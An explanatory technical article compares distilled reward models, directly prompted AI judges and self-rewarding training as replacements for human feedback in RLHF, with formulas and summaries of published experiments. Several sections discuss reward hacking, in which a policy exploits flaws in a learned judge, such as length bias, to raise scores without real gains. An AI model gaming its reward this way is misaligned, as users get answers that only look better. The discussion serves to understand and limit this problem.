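# Three ways to replace human feedback with AI feedback: distilled reward models, directly prompted judges and self-rewarding

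## What AI feedback replaces and how the three methods differ

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as the clarity of a summary or the helpfulness of a reply. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains on the second model's scores. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps most of this process but uses a language model instead of people to compare the answers.

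Developers can replace human feedback with AI feedback in three ways. They can train a separate scoring model, called a distilled reward model, on AI judgments collected in advance. They can prompt a general-purpose model, called a directly prompted judge, to score each new answer during training. Or they can have the model being trained judge its own answers, which is called self-rewarding. All three build on the mathematics of RLHF and share its best-known failure, so it helps to understand RLHF first.

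### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF begins with a model that already answers questions. A base model, trained on large amounts of text, only continues its input. It might follow "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Fine-tuning on example questions and answers trains the model to answer instead. The model then writes several answers to the same prompt, and people pick the ones they prefer. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method became the standard, developers used about 33,000 prompts at this stage. People ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

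Training needs a score for answers that no person has read. The reward model supplies it. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into one number instead of more text. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, which ties the probability of a preference to the gap between two scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big)$$

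Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one and $r_\phi$ the reward model's score. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and an answer that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the dataset $D$ as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss:

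$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_c, y_r) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all pairs. A pair adds 0.69 to the loss when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. A reward of 7 from such a model therefore has no meaning by itself.

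In the last stage the language model, now the policy, writes new answers and receives a score for each. The training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, subject to a penalty for moving too far from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

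The first term is the average score of the policy $\pi$'s answers to a set of prompts, here called $D$. The second is the KL penalty, which uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ to measure how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Software estimates the divergence from sampled answers by subtracting the log-probability under the frozen copy from the log-probability under the policy. An answer that is now ten times as likely as before contributes about 2.3. A larger constant $\beta$ strengthens the penalty, which keeps the policy closer to its starting point but leaves it less room to increase reward. The penalty is steepest for answers that the starting model would hardly ever have written, which are also the answers least covered by a reward model's training data.

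### GRPO and DPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, is one way to carry out that last stage. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each receives a reward $r_i$. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

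Four answers with scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 get advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, and it clips the incentive for large changes in any one step. PPO, an older algorithm, needs an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO doesn't, which saves memory. If an AI judge scores every answer one point too high, the advantages stay the same because the extra point cancels when the group's mean is subtracted. But if the judge gives every answer an 8, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the scores. Dividing by the standard deviation also inflates small differences, a drawback that Lambert discusses. If a group's scores differ only because of random noise in the judge's scoring, GRPO scales that noise up to the size of a real signal.

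Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It starts from a mathematical fact about the KL-penalised objective: the best possible policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Turned around, this expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and so drops out of any comparison. With $h(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$ in place of the reward model's score, the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

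$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(h(y_c) - h(y_r)\big)\Big]$$

which developers can minimise directly on a file of chosen and rejected answers. The policy $\pi_\theta$ raises the relative probability of the chosen answer over the rejected one. It may do so while both become less likely, since only the gap enters the loss. In its plain form DPO uses no fresh answers during training. Lambert reports that several comparisons put reinforcement learning slightly ahead, and that developers still use DPO widely because it is so much simpler.

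### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when the training reward rises without a matching rise in real quality. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy that drifts toward text that the reward model scores highly but that is poor or unnatural. Lambert discusses the problem as over-optimization and distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. A policy that hacks its reward gets higher scores even on new prompts, but the scores no longer track what people want. Typical results are long, confident answers that help no more than short ones, or strings of rare words that happen to score well.

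A 2022 Anthropic experiment, which Lambert reproduces, shows over-optimisation. The researchers split their human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised the policy against one model and kept the other for checking. Both scores rose until about 150,000 training samples. After that, gains on the first model no longer carried over to the second. Without the second model, the researchers would not have seen the problem. The KL penalty slows over-optimisation, but Lambert considers some of it unavoidable wherever the reward comes from a learned model. An AI judge is also a learned model, so replacing human feedback with AI feedback does not remove the problem.

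### Two questions that separate the methods

AI feedback replaces only the person who reads the answers and says which is better. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise but more bias. This matters for reward hacking because other annotators will often outvote a tired annotator who prefers the wrong summary, but an AI judge that favours long answers tends to do so across thousands of comparisons, which consistently trains the policy to write at length.

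The methods differ in whether developers train a reward model on the AI's judgments beforehand or request judgments during policy training, and in whether the judge is a separate model or the policy itself.

| Method | Stored or live | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled reward model | Stored in the weights of a reward model | A separate model, which labels the training data |
| Directly prompted judge | Live, for each new answer | A separate general-purpose model |
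| Self-rewarding | Live, at each step or in each round | The policy or a recent copy of it |

The distilled approach began with Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. Lee and colleagues introduced the directly prompted approach as "direct-RLAIF", and Yuan and colleagues named self-rewarding in 2024.

Storing the judgments in a reward model creates a problem that Lee and colleagues call staleness. Developers typically train the reward model on answers from the initial policy. As training continues, the policy's answers look less and less like those, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Developers can periodically retrain the reward model on fresh answers, but this slows the process. A directly prompted judge avoids staleness because it isn't trained on a set of answers for the task, though a general-purpose model can still misjudge an unusual answer.

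A separate judge can be much stronger than the policy, and its standard stays fixed unless someone replaces the model. When the policy judges itself, each update also changes the judge, so its judging may improve along with its writing, or an error may carry into the next round of training. There is also reason to expect shared blind spots, because a model that does not recognise a false claim while writing it may not recognise it while grading.

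*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, defines self-reward much more broadly than the table does. It includes any feedback that a policy draws from itself without added rules or outside models, such as majority voting among its own answers or the probability that the base model assigns to an answer. In the table, self-rewarding means that the model reads an answer and judges it, which doesn't happen in either of these cases.

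### Borderline cases

Many developers have a strong model label pairs of answers and then run DPO on the pairs, without a reward model. This method is most similar to the distilled reward model, because the judge is separate from the policy and its judgments are stored, though in a dataset instead of a reward model. Staleness is more severe, because a fixed set of pairs cannot score anything the policy writes later. The 2026 survey classifies methods that use DPO's implicit reward as self-reward, since the formula contains the policy's own probabilities. That describes the arithmetic correctly, but the preferences still came from an outside model. If the policy had labelled the pairs, the method would be self-rewarding, with DPO as the training algorithm. Some datasets are built without a judge. Lambert recounts that developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took the chosen answers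 from a large Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from a very small one, and relied on the difference in quality between the two.

A second difficult case is a trained judge that reasons in text before it scores. Suppose that developers fine-tune a smaller model on a strong model's verdicts and reasons, then let it write out its reasoning about each new answer before giving a score. This is a distilled reward model, even though it looks like a directly prompted judge, because its weights hold another model's judgments, which can go stale. The written reasoning may still matter. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, argue that reward models which output only a number are prone to reward hacking because they do not reason before scoring. Their own judge fits neither category exactly. They trained it by reinforcement learning with verifiable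 rewards, meaning rewards that a rule can check, rather than on a stronger model's opinions, and then had it compare several of the policy's answers at once.

The hardest case to classify is a frozen copy of the policy used as the judge. In one experiment on helpful dialogue, Lee and colleagues used the same checkpoint (saved set of weights) as both the judge and the starting policy, which they call strict self-improvement. Only the policy was then trained, so the two models differed after the first update. This makes the method a directly prompted judge with a fixed standard, though the judge began with all of the policy's blind spots. It would become self-rewarding if developers kept replacing the judge with newer copies of the policy. Lee and colleagues do not count their summarisation experiment as strict self-improvement, because the judge was a general instruction-tuned model and the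 policy was a model of the same size with further training on summaries.

Published terminology hides most of these differences. Lambert gives "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model) as another name for generative reward modelling, and uses it for both models that are only prompted to judge and models trained to judge. Aggarwal and colleagues use "LLM-judge" for judges they trained themselves. The same phrase often means a model that grades finished systems on a benchmark and supplies no training reward. To interpret a result about "LLM judges", a reader therefore needs to know whether the judge was trained for the task and whether it gave its verdicts before or during the policy's training.

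### What people still supply

People choose the prompts, and so decide which situations the policy is trained on. Lee and colleagues took their prompts from Reddit posts and existing conversations between people and an AI assistant.

People also decide what counts as good. For summaries, Lee and colleagues told the judge that a score of 1 meant "awful" and 10 meant a perfect summary; for dialogue, the lowest score meant a "useless and dishonest" response. In Constitutional AI, the standard is a list of written principles. Other developers give the judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often weighted, for checking an answer. Models now write many rubrics, but they follow human instructions. In one example that Lambert reprints, the model must write 7 to 20 criteria per science question, with weights from 1 to 5 for merits and negative weights for common mistakes. People then specify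 how to grade answers instead of judging each one. Self-rewarding needs this input as much as the other methods do, since a policy cannot grade its answers without some instruction about what to look for.

Finally, somebody has to check the result against something other than the training reward. Lee and colleagues had people rank the competing policies' outputs on summarization and helpful dialogue, and label individual replies as harmless or harmful. They argue that for medicine, law and employment, preferences from trained human experts should remain the gold standard.

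## The three procedures step by step, and the data each needs

One Reddit post in the summarisation experiments of Lee and colleagues is from someone who adopted kittens from an agency and found that they had caught a parasite in its foster home. The writer wants the adoption fee back, although the agency had a disclaimer refusing liability for vet bills. Of two candidate summaries, Summary 1 includes the disclaimer, a diagnosis of Giardia two days after the adoption, and the question of how to recover the fee. Summary 2 is shorter and mentions only the parasite and the question of reimbursement. Lee and colleagues treat the Giardia detail as a hallucination, a claim the post doesn't support. Summary 2 avoids this detail but is less complete, so it isn't obvious which summary a careful reader would choose. The three methods differ in how they turn this kind of difference into a training signal.

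### Distilled reward models

The first step is to label pairs of answers. Lee and colleagues gave the labelling model instructions, the post, both summaries and a closing line, "Preferred Summary=". The instructions defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much like a guide for human annotators. They first had the model write an explanation of which summary was better, then added it to the prompt before asking for a choice. For the kitten post, the model's explanation favoured Summary 1 and described it as accurate, despite the Giardia claim. When they sampled the explanation with more randomness, the model preferred Summary 2 and wrongly attributed the Giardia detail in Summary 1 to it.

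Lee and colleagues took the verdict from the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" as the next token (a word or piece of a word), not from the text it generated. They rescaled the two probabilities to add up to one, which preserves the difference between a confident choice and a near tie.

They also labelled every pair twice, with the summaries in both orders, because language models often favour a position regardless of content. The smallest model they tested chose the same position in 56% of cases after the swap. Suppose the judge gives Summary 1 a probability of 0.7 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second. The average is 0.6, a mild preference for Summary 1. A judge influenced only by position might give 0.7 and 0.3, which average to 0.5, or no preference.

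The second step is to train the reward model on these soft labels. With $p$ as the averaged preference for Summary 1, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ as the reward model's scores for the two summaries, the cross-entropy loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\Big[\,p \log \sigma(r_1 - r_2) + (1-p)\log \sigma(r_2 - r_1)\Big]$$

If the reward model gives the summaries 1.2 and 0.8, the gap of 0.4 corresponds to a 59.9% chance that Summary 1 is preferred, and the loss is about 0.67. The loss cannot go noticeably lower because the predicted probability already matches the label closely. A gap of two points would raise the loss to 0.93. With a hard label of $p = 1$, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and training would keep widening the gap. Soft labels train the reward model on the judge's confidence as well as its preference.

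In the last step the policy writes new summaries and the reward model scores them. Lee and colleagues took their pairs from an OpenAI dataset of 92,000 comparisons and ran the policy on the training portion of 123,000 Reddit posts. The labelling model has no role in this step, so developers can use a large one. In the main experiment the labelling model was PaLM 2 L, while the reward model and the policy both started from the much smaller PaLM 2 XS.

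The OpenAI pairs already had human labels. Lee and colleagues used some of these labels to choose the labelling prompt, but did not train the AI-feedback reward model on any of them. On 3,000 to 4,000 examples per task, they compared how often the labels produced by about a dozen prompt designs agreed with the human labels. A developer with no human labels would have to choose a prompt without this check.

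### Constitutional AI

The earlier procedure in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) has an additional stage before reward-model training. The researchers began with an assistant that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. In one example, a user asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommended an app. The researchers then instructed the same model to criticise its answer, and its critique included the invasion of privacy and the possible illegality. Finally, they told it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advised against breaking into the wifi.

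They repeated the critique and revision four times per prompt, each time under a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. They did this for 182,831 prompts, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a language model. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary requests so that it would stay helpful. They wanted reinforcement learning to start from a model that already gave mostly acceptable answers, so that less had to be learned by trial and error.

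They then built a distilled reward model. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate pretrained model chose between them in a multiple-choice question. One principle was to pick the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The labels were probabilities, as in the later work of Lee and colleagues, and they worked much better than labels that recorded only which answer was chosen.

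This produced 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. The 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness still came from people. Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on both sets, and the assistant they started with had also learned from human comparisons of helpfulness. They used no human labels for harmlessness, as they claim, but the procedure as a whole relied on a large amount of human feedback.

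Bai and colleagues also had the judge reason in writing before it chose. The judge usually named the winner in its reasoning, so the probabilities that followed were almost all close to 0 or 1. A policy trained on these labels gave more extreme responses, so the researchers clamped every probability to the range from 0.4 to 0.6. A label of 0.98 pushes the reward model toward a gap of 3.9 points between the two answers' scores, whereas a label of 0.6 pushes it toward 0.4. But clamping can give a clear case and a slight preference the same label.

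### Staleness and retraining

Staleness depends partly on which model wrote the labelled answers. Bai and colleagues generated their pairs with the same model they then trained with reinforcement learning, and expected this to help because the policy's early answers would resemble the labelled ones. Lee and colleagues' summarisation pairs often came from other policies, so there was some mismatch between the labelled answers and their policy's answers from the first step.

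Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse staleness as a distribution shift. A reward model of limited capacity can't match human preferences everywhere, so training makes it as accurate as possible on average over the pairs in its dataset, and it may be inaccurate on answers that are rare there. These errors begin to matter once the policy has learned to write those answers often. They show that even unlimited labels on the initial policy's answers may not fix this, because those labels would mostly be for answers unlike the ones the policy now writes.

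*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) tested how much retraining on fresh answers helps. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro stood in for human annotators. In the offline version, all comparisons were between answers from the initial policy. In the periodic version, the researchers collected new answers after every 25,600 comparisons and retrained the policy and its reward model from their starting points on all the data gathered so far. In the online version, they updated the policy and its reward model after every 64 comparisons.

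Both versions with fresh answers did much better than the offline one for the same number of labels. The best system needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000. But that system also selected the pairs its reward model was most uncertain about, so fresh answers account for only part of the tenfold reduction. The simulated annotator also measured the final win rates, so the experiment could not have detected a policy that exploited the annotator's mistakes. Asghari and colleagues note that retraining from scratch more often gives better results but soon takes too much computation, so they used small updates instead.

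Small updates to the reward model can also do harm. In an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) reports that naive updating during reinforcement learning quickly reduced the reward model's accuracy almost to chance. The policy then did worse than with a reward model that was never updated. Updating helped only with an additional method for balancing the updates.

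Ackermann and colleagues propose a cheaper remedy that needs no new answers or labels. It retrains the reward model on the old pairs but gives more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to write. The weight of a pair is

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the policy that wrote the pair and $\pi_{\text{now}}$ the current one. If the current policy is twice as likely to write the chosen summary and three times as likely to write the rejected one, the pair counts six times as much as before. They retrained after every 100,000 training samples and tested the method on the same kind of Reddit summaries. With a small Pythia model as the policy, the win rate against the reference summaries rose from 62.9% under ordinary training to 73.6%, according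 to a gold judge. With GPT-4.1 nano supplying the labels and the final verdicts, it rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

The reweighting probably doesn't account for most of the improvement. Ackermann and colleagues also moved the reference point of the KL penalty to the current policy at each retraining, which lets the policy move further from its starting point. In a single-run comparison, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. The weights also barely changed the proportions of the data used for retraining, because the researchers raised each weight to the power of 0.001 to keep a few pairs from dominating. This turns a ratio of one million into a weight of about 1.014.

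### Directly prompted judges

A directly prompted judge requires no pairs and no labelling stage. In the version of Lee and colleagues, the policy writes a summary of the kitten post, and the judge receives the post, the summary and an instruction to rate it from 1 to 10. The researchers then read the probability of each possible score and compute the weighted average:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

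Suppose the judge gives Summary 1 a probability of 0.2 for a score of 6, 0.5 for 7 and 0.3 for 8. The weighted score is 7.1. Lee and colleagues rescale scores to the range from −1 to 1, where 7.1 becomes about 0.36. This number is used as the reward, instead of the reward model's output used in the distilled method.

The weighting matters because judges tend to use few distinct scores. If Summary 2 had probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for the same three scores, its most likely score would also be 7, and a system that used only the most likely score would score the summaries equally. Its weighted score is 6.9, or about 0.31 after rescaling, so Summary 1 still scores slightly higher.

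The judge also sees only one summary at a time. This prevents the order of summaries in the prompt from affecting its judgment, but it has to apply the same standard to every summary throughout training. If it slightly favors long summaries, there is no second summary in the prompt to make the difference obvious.

The two procedures also use AI judgments differently. Labelling 92,000 pairs in both orders takes 184,000 verdicts, after which the labelling model is no longer needed. A live judge has to score every summary the policy writes during training. Lee and colleagues trained for eight passes over the posts, which comes to roughly 930,000 scores if the policy writes one summary per post in each pass. They used the small PaLM 2 XS as the live judge to save computing power. This method needs more judgments but avoids staleness, and human raters preferred its summaries to those from a policy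 trained with a reward model distilled from the same judge's labels.

### Rubrics for individual prompts

A judge asked for a single score from 1 to 10 has to decide what matters, and a rubric specifies much of this in advance. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) distinguish a constitution, which applies the same principles to every prompt, from a rubric written for one prompt or one domain. The 16 principles of Bai and colleagues are a constitution. A rubric for a single prompt can include details that matter only for that prompt, such as the agency's disclaimer in the kitten post.

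Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the basic calculation. The judge decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. Gunjal and colleagues used four categories with hand-picked weights: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls to avoid. Their experiments covered medicine and science, but the same weights can also be used in an invented rubric for the kitten post.

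| Criterion | Weight | Summary 1 | Summary 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the parasite and the request for money back | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Mentions the disclaimer | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Specifies the adoption fee | 0.3 | Met | Not met |
| Adds nothing that is missing from the post | 0.9 | Not met | Met |
| **Reward** | | **2.0 / 2.9 = 0.69** | **1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66** |

Summary 1 wins narrowly, but Summary 2 would win if the last criterion had a weight above 1.0. Gunjal and colleagues found such fixed weights easy to interpret, but hard to tune and sometimes brittle. The small gap may also have a large effect. If GRPO used only these two summaries as a group, dividing by the standard deviation would give them advantages of 1 and −1, the same as if the rewards had been 1 and 0.

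Some rubrics describe faults and give them negative weights. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula in which an answer earns the absolute value of that weight when the judge finds the fault absent. Rewriting the last criterion as "adds details that are missing from the post", with a weight of −0.9, would therefore leave both rewards unchanged.

The judge can also read the whole rubric and give one overall rating from 1 to 10, which removes the need to combine scores for separate criteria. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, and it was their strongest variant overall. It also needs only one judgment per answer, rather than one per criterion. They sampled 16 answers per prompt and had 7 to 20 criteria per rubric, so checking criteria separately would take 112 to 320 judgments per prompt in each pass.

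A directly prompted judge needs more data when it uses rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues had about 20,000 prompts in each domain, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote a rubric for each prompt from a reference answer. Rubrics written without reference answers led to a weaker policy. This approach therefore avoids labelling pairs, but every training prompt needs either a good reference answer or a rubric written by an expert.

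A judge that uses a rubric can be a distilled reward model rather than a directly prompted judge. To make checking during training faster and more accurate, *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters to imitate the judgments of one with 32 billion. The distilled model checks all the criteria in one pass and reports which ones the answer meets.

### Self-rewarding in rounds

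Self-rewarding starts with a model that can judge as well as answer. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a base model from Meta, on two small sets of examples. The first had 3,200 instructions with high-quality answers that people had written for the Open Assistant project. The second had 1,630 examples of judging, each showing an instruction and an answer, followed by a short justification and a score out of 5.

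Open Assistant had human rankings of answers but no written evaluations, so the researchers had a model fine-tuned on the first set write them. They kept its evaluations as judging examples only where its scores put the answers in the same order as people had. They also discarded some of the examples with a score of 4, because the model gave that score so often.

Each round then has four steps.

1. A model writes new prompts, with existing ones as examples.
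2. The current policy writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same policy scores every answer three times out of 5, and the researchers average the scores. The scoring prompt adds a point for each of five qualities, from basic relevance to expert knowledge.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a pair for DPO. If their scores are equal, the researchers drop the prompt.

Suppose the kitten post is one of the prompts, and the policy's four summaries have average scores of 4.3, 3.7, 3.7 and 2.7. If Summary 1 has the highest score and Summary 2 the lowest, they form the pair, and the other two summaries are not used. DPO then makes Summary 1 more likely relative to Summary 2. It would do the same if the lowest score had been 4.0, because the pair records only which summary scored higher. Training therefore uses only part of the information in the averaged scores, whereas the distilled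 method makes full use of its soft labels.

The first round produced 3,964 pairs. A second model, trained on those pairs, answered the next set of prompts and scored its own answers, which produced 6,942 pairs for training a third. With four answers per prompt and three scores per answer, the first round must have taken at least 47,568 judgments, and more if ties were common. The judge changes only between rounds. If the policy does not penalise a summary for mentioning Giardia when the post never does, DPO favours summaries with such additions, and the policy trained to write them judges the next round.

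Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers turned out to be important. Yuan and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on 11,254 answers that the model had given full marks, without any rejected answers, and saw no improvement.

The judging examples also mattered. When the researchers left them out, the model sometimes failed to produce a score in the required format, and the scores it gave were mostly 4, so most prompts had no highest- and lowest-scoring answers to pair. The same number of new prompts yielded only 541 pairs in the first round and 429 in the second. The later models still improved, but they performed much worse than those that had started with judging examples.

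The loop relied on two outside models. Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta had already trained on more than a million human annotations, generated the new prompts. Yuan and colleagues fixed this pool of prompts in advance to save time, and a small check suggested that the self-rewarding models could write usable prompts too. They also used Anthropic's Claude 2 to compare checkpoints and decide when to stop training. The policy supplied all of the preferences, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen without any outside model.

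### Self-rewarding at every step

Online versions drop the rounds and have the policy score its own answers during reinforcement learning. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) applied this to Qwen3-32B on medical questions. At each step, the policy writes four answers per prompt. A copy of the policy from the start of that step checks each answer against the prompt's rubric, one criterion at a time. GRPO then updates the policy using the results.

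Every answer contributes to the update, including the middling ones that Yuan and colleagues would have dropped, and the size of the gaps between scores affects it. The judge changes after every step instead of twice in the whole experiment, so it has less time to fall behind the policy, but there is no fixed period for testing a new judge before training on its scores. Ye and colleagues left out the KL penalty, so nothing in the objective kept the policy or the judge close to the starting model.

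Their rubrics averaged about 11 criteria, which makes 44 judgments per prompt at each step, or about 1.8 million over ten passes through 4,000 prompts. The reward is the sum of points for all criteria that apply, including negative points for faults, divided by the total positive points available. Negative results are set to 0. If the kitten rubric counted the unsupported detail as a fault worth −0.9, Summary 1 would get 1.1 out of 2.0, or 0.55, and Summary 2 would get 0.50. If the faults outweigh the merits in every answer in a group, all the answers score 0 and the prompt provides no training signal for GRPO.

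The procedures also differ in what humans contribute. Yuan and colleagues needed human answers and rankings to teach the model to judge, but it could then work on new prompts without further human input. Ye and colleagues didn't train Qwen3-32B to judge, because it could already check criteria reasonably well. They relied on HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI with rubrics written by physicians, since every training prompt needed a rubric. Machine-generated prompts and rubrics also helped, but less. A weaker model may need both rubrics and training in judging, since adding 1,000 examples graded by GPT-4.1 improved results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but not for the larger one.

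### What each method needs

The three methods differ mainly in what developers must collect before training and what must be available during training. The table gives the general requirement first, then figures from the published procedures. Even the distilled method doesn't require a stronger model, since Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model on labels from a judge no larger than the policy.

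| | Distilled reward model | Directly prompted judge | Self-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | One set for labelling and one for policy training, which may overlap. Lee and colleagues: 123,000 posts for summarisation | One set for policy training, with a rubric for each prompt if the judge uses them. Gunjal and colleagues: about 20,000 per domain | Seed prompts and new ones for each round, or one set with rubrics. Ye and colleagues: 4,000 |
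| Answer pairs | Needed before training. Lee and colleagues: 92,000 | None | None in advance; the policy's own answers supply them in each round. Yuan and colleagues: 3,964, then 6,942. Online versions need none |
| AI labels | A fixed number, all before policy training. Bai and colleagues: 182,831 | At least one for every answer the policy writes | Several for every answer the policy writes, all from the policy |
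| Human labels | Optional for training, useful for choosing the labelling prompt. Bai and colleagues: 135,296 for helpfulness | None for the scores; experts may write rubrics or reference answers | Rankings behind 1,630 judging examples, plus 3,200 human-written answers, for Yuan and colleagues; physician-written rubrics for Ye and colleagues |
| Access to a stronger model | Useful, and only while labelling | Useful, but throughout policy training | Not needed for the scores; may help with prompts or judging examples |
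| A policy already able to judge | No | No | Yes, or enough examples to teach it |

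## Direct comparisons of the methods on the same task

To compare the three methods fairly, researchers would have to train the same starting model on the same prompts and change only the source of the reward. Few experiments come close. Most include only two of the methods, and several also change the judge's size or the question it answers. A policy trained on one model's judgments may also look better than it is when the same model grades the final result.

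### Human and AI feedback, rated by people

Lee and colleagues ran the best-known comparison, which first appeared in 2023 and used Google's PaLM 2 models. People ranked answers from the competing policies, with no ties allowed. Across all the experiments, three people rated each of about 2,000 sets of answers.

For summaries, raters preferred the policy trained on AI feedback to the baseline, the same model before reinforcement learning, 71% of the time. They preferred the policy trained on human feedback to the baseline 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. When raters compared the two trained policies directly, they preferred the one trained on AI feedback 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on dialogue. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split.

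AI feedback did better than human feedback on harmless dialogue. Raters labelled each reply separately as harmless or harmful, because many replies were equally safe and so hard to rank. They judged 88% of replies harmless after training with AI feedback, 76% after training with human feedback and 64% for the baseline. This measure leaves out helpfulness, so a policy could score higher by refusing more requests.

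Length explains a good part of the gains on summaries. Summaries from the AI-feedback policy averaged 164 characters, against 161 for human feedback and 132 for the baseline, and raters tend to favour longer summaries. Lee and colleagues estimated the win rates for summaries of equal length, using a logistic regression that predicts a rater's choice from the ratio of the two lengths. The win rate over the baseline fell from 71% to 59% for AI feedback and from 73% to 61% for human feedback. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of feedback produced a meaningful improvement after this correction.

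A win rate also depends on the quality of the baseline. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the gains reported for open models may come partly from using a weaker model to write the fine-tuning examples than to give the feedback. If a stronger model had written the examples, the feedback might have led to less improvement. The paper also found that the gains varied with the model being trained and with the evaluator. The quality of the baseline is less of a concern when two methods share one and raters compare their outputs directly.

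### Distilled and direct rewards from the same small judge

To compare distillation with direct prompting, Lee and colleagues used the same small judge, PaLM 2 XS, for both methods instead of PaLM 2 L, the large judge from their main experiments. People again rated the results.

| Comparison on summaries | Win rate | Win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled over baseline | 68% | 59% |
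| Direct over baseline | 74% | 65% |
| Direct over distilled | 60% | 56% |

Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons for the advantage of direct prompting. The policy learns from the judge itself instead of from a reward model that imperfectly reproduces the judge's preferences, and the judge doesn't become outdated as the policy's answers change. Both are plausible, but the experiment can't separate their effects. Retraining the reward model on fresh summaries would have helped to do this.

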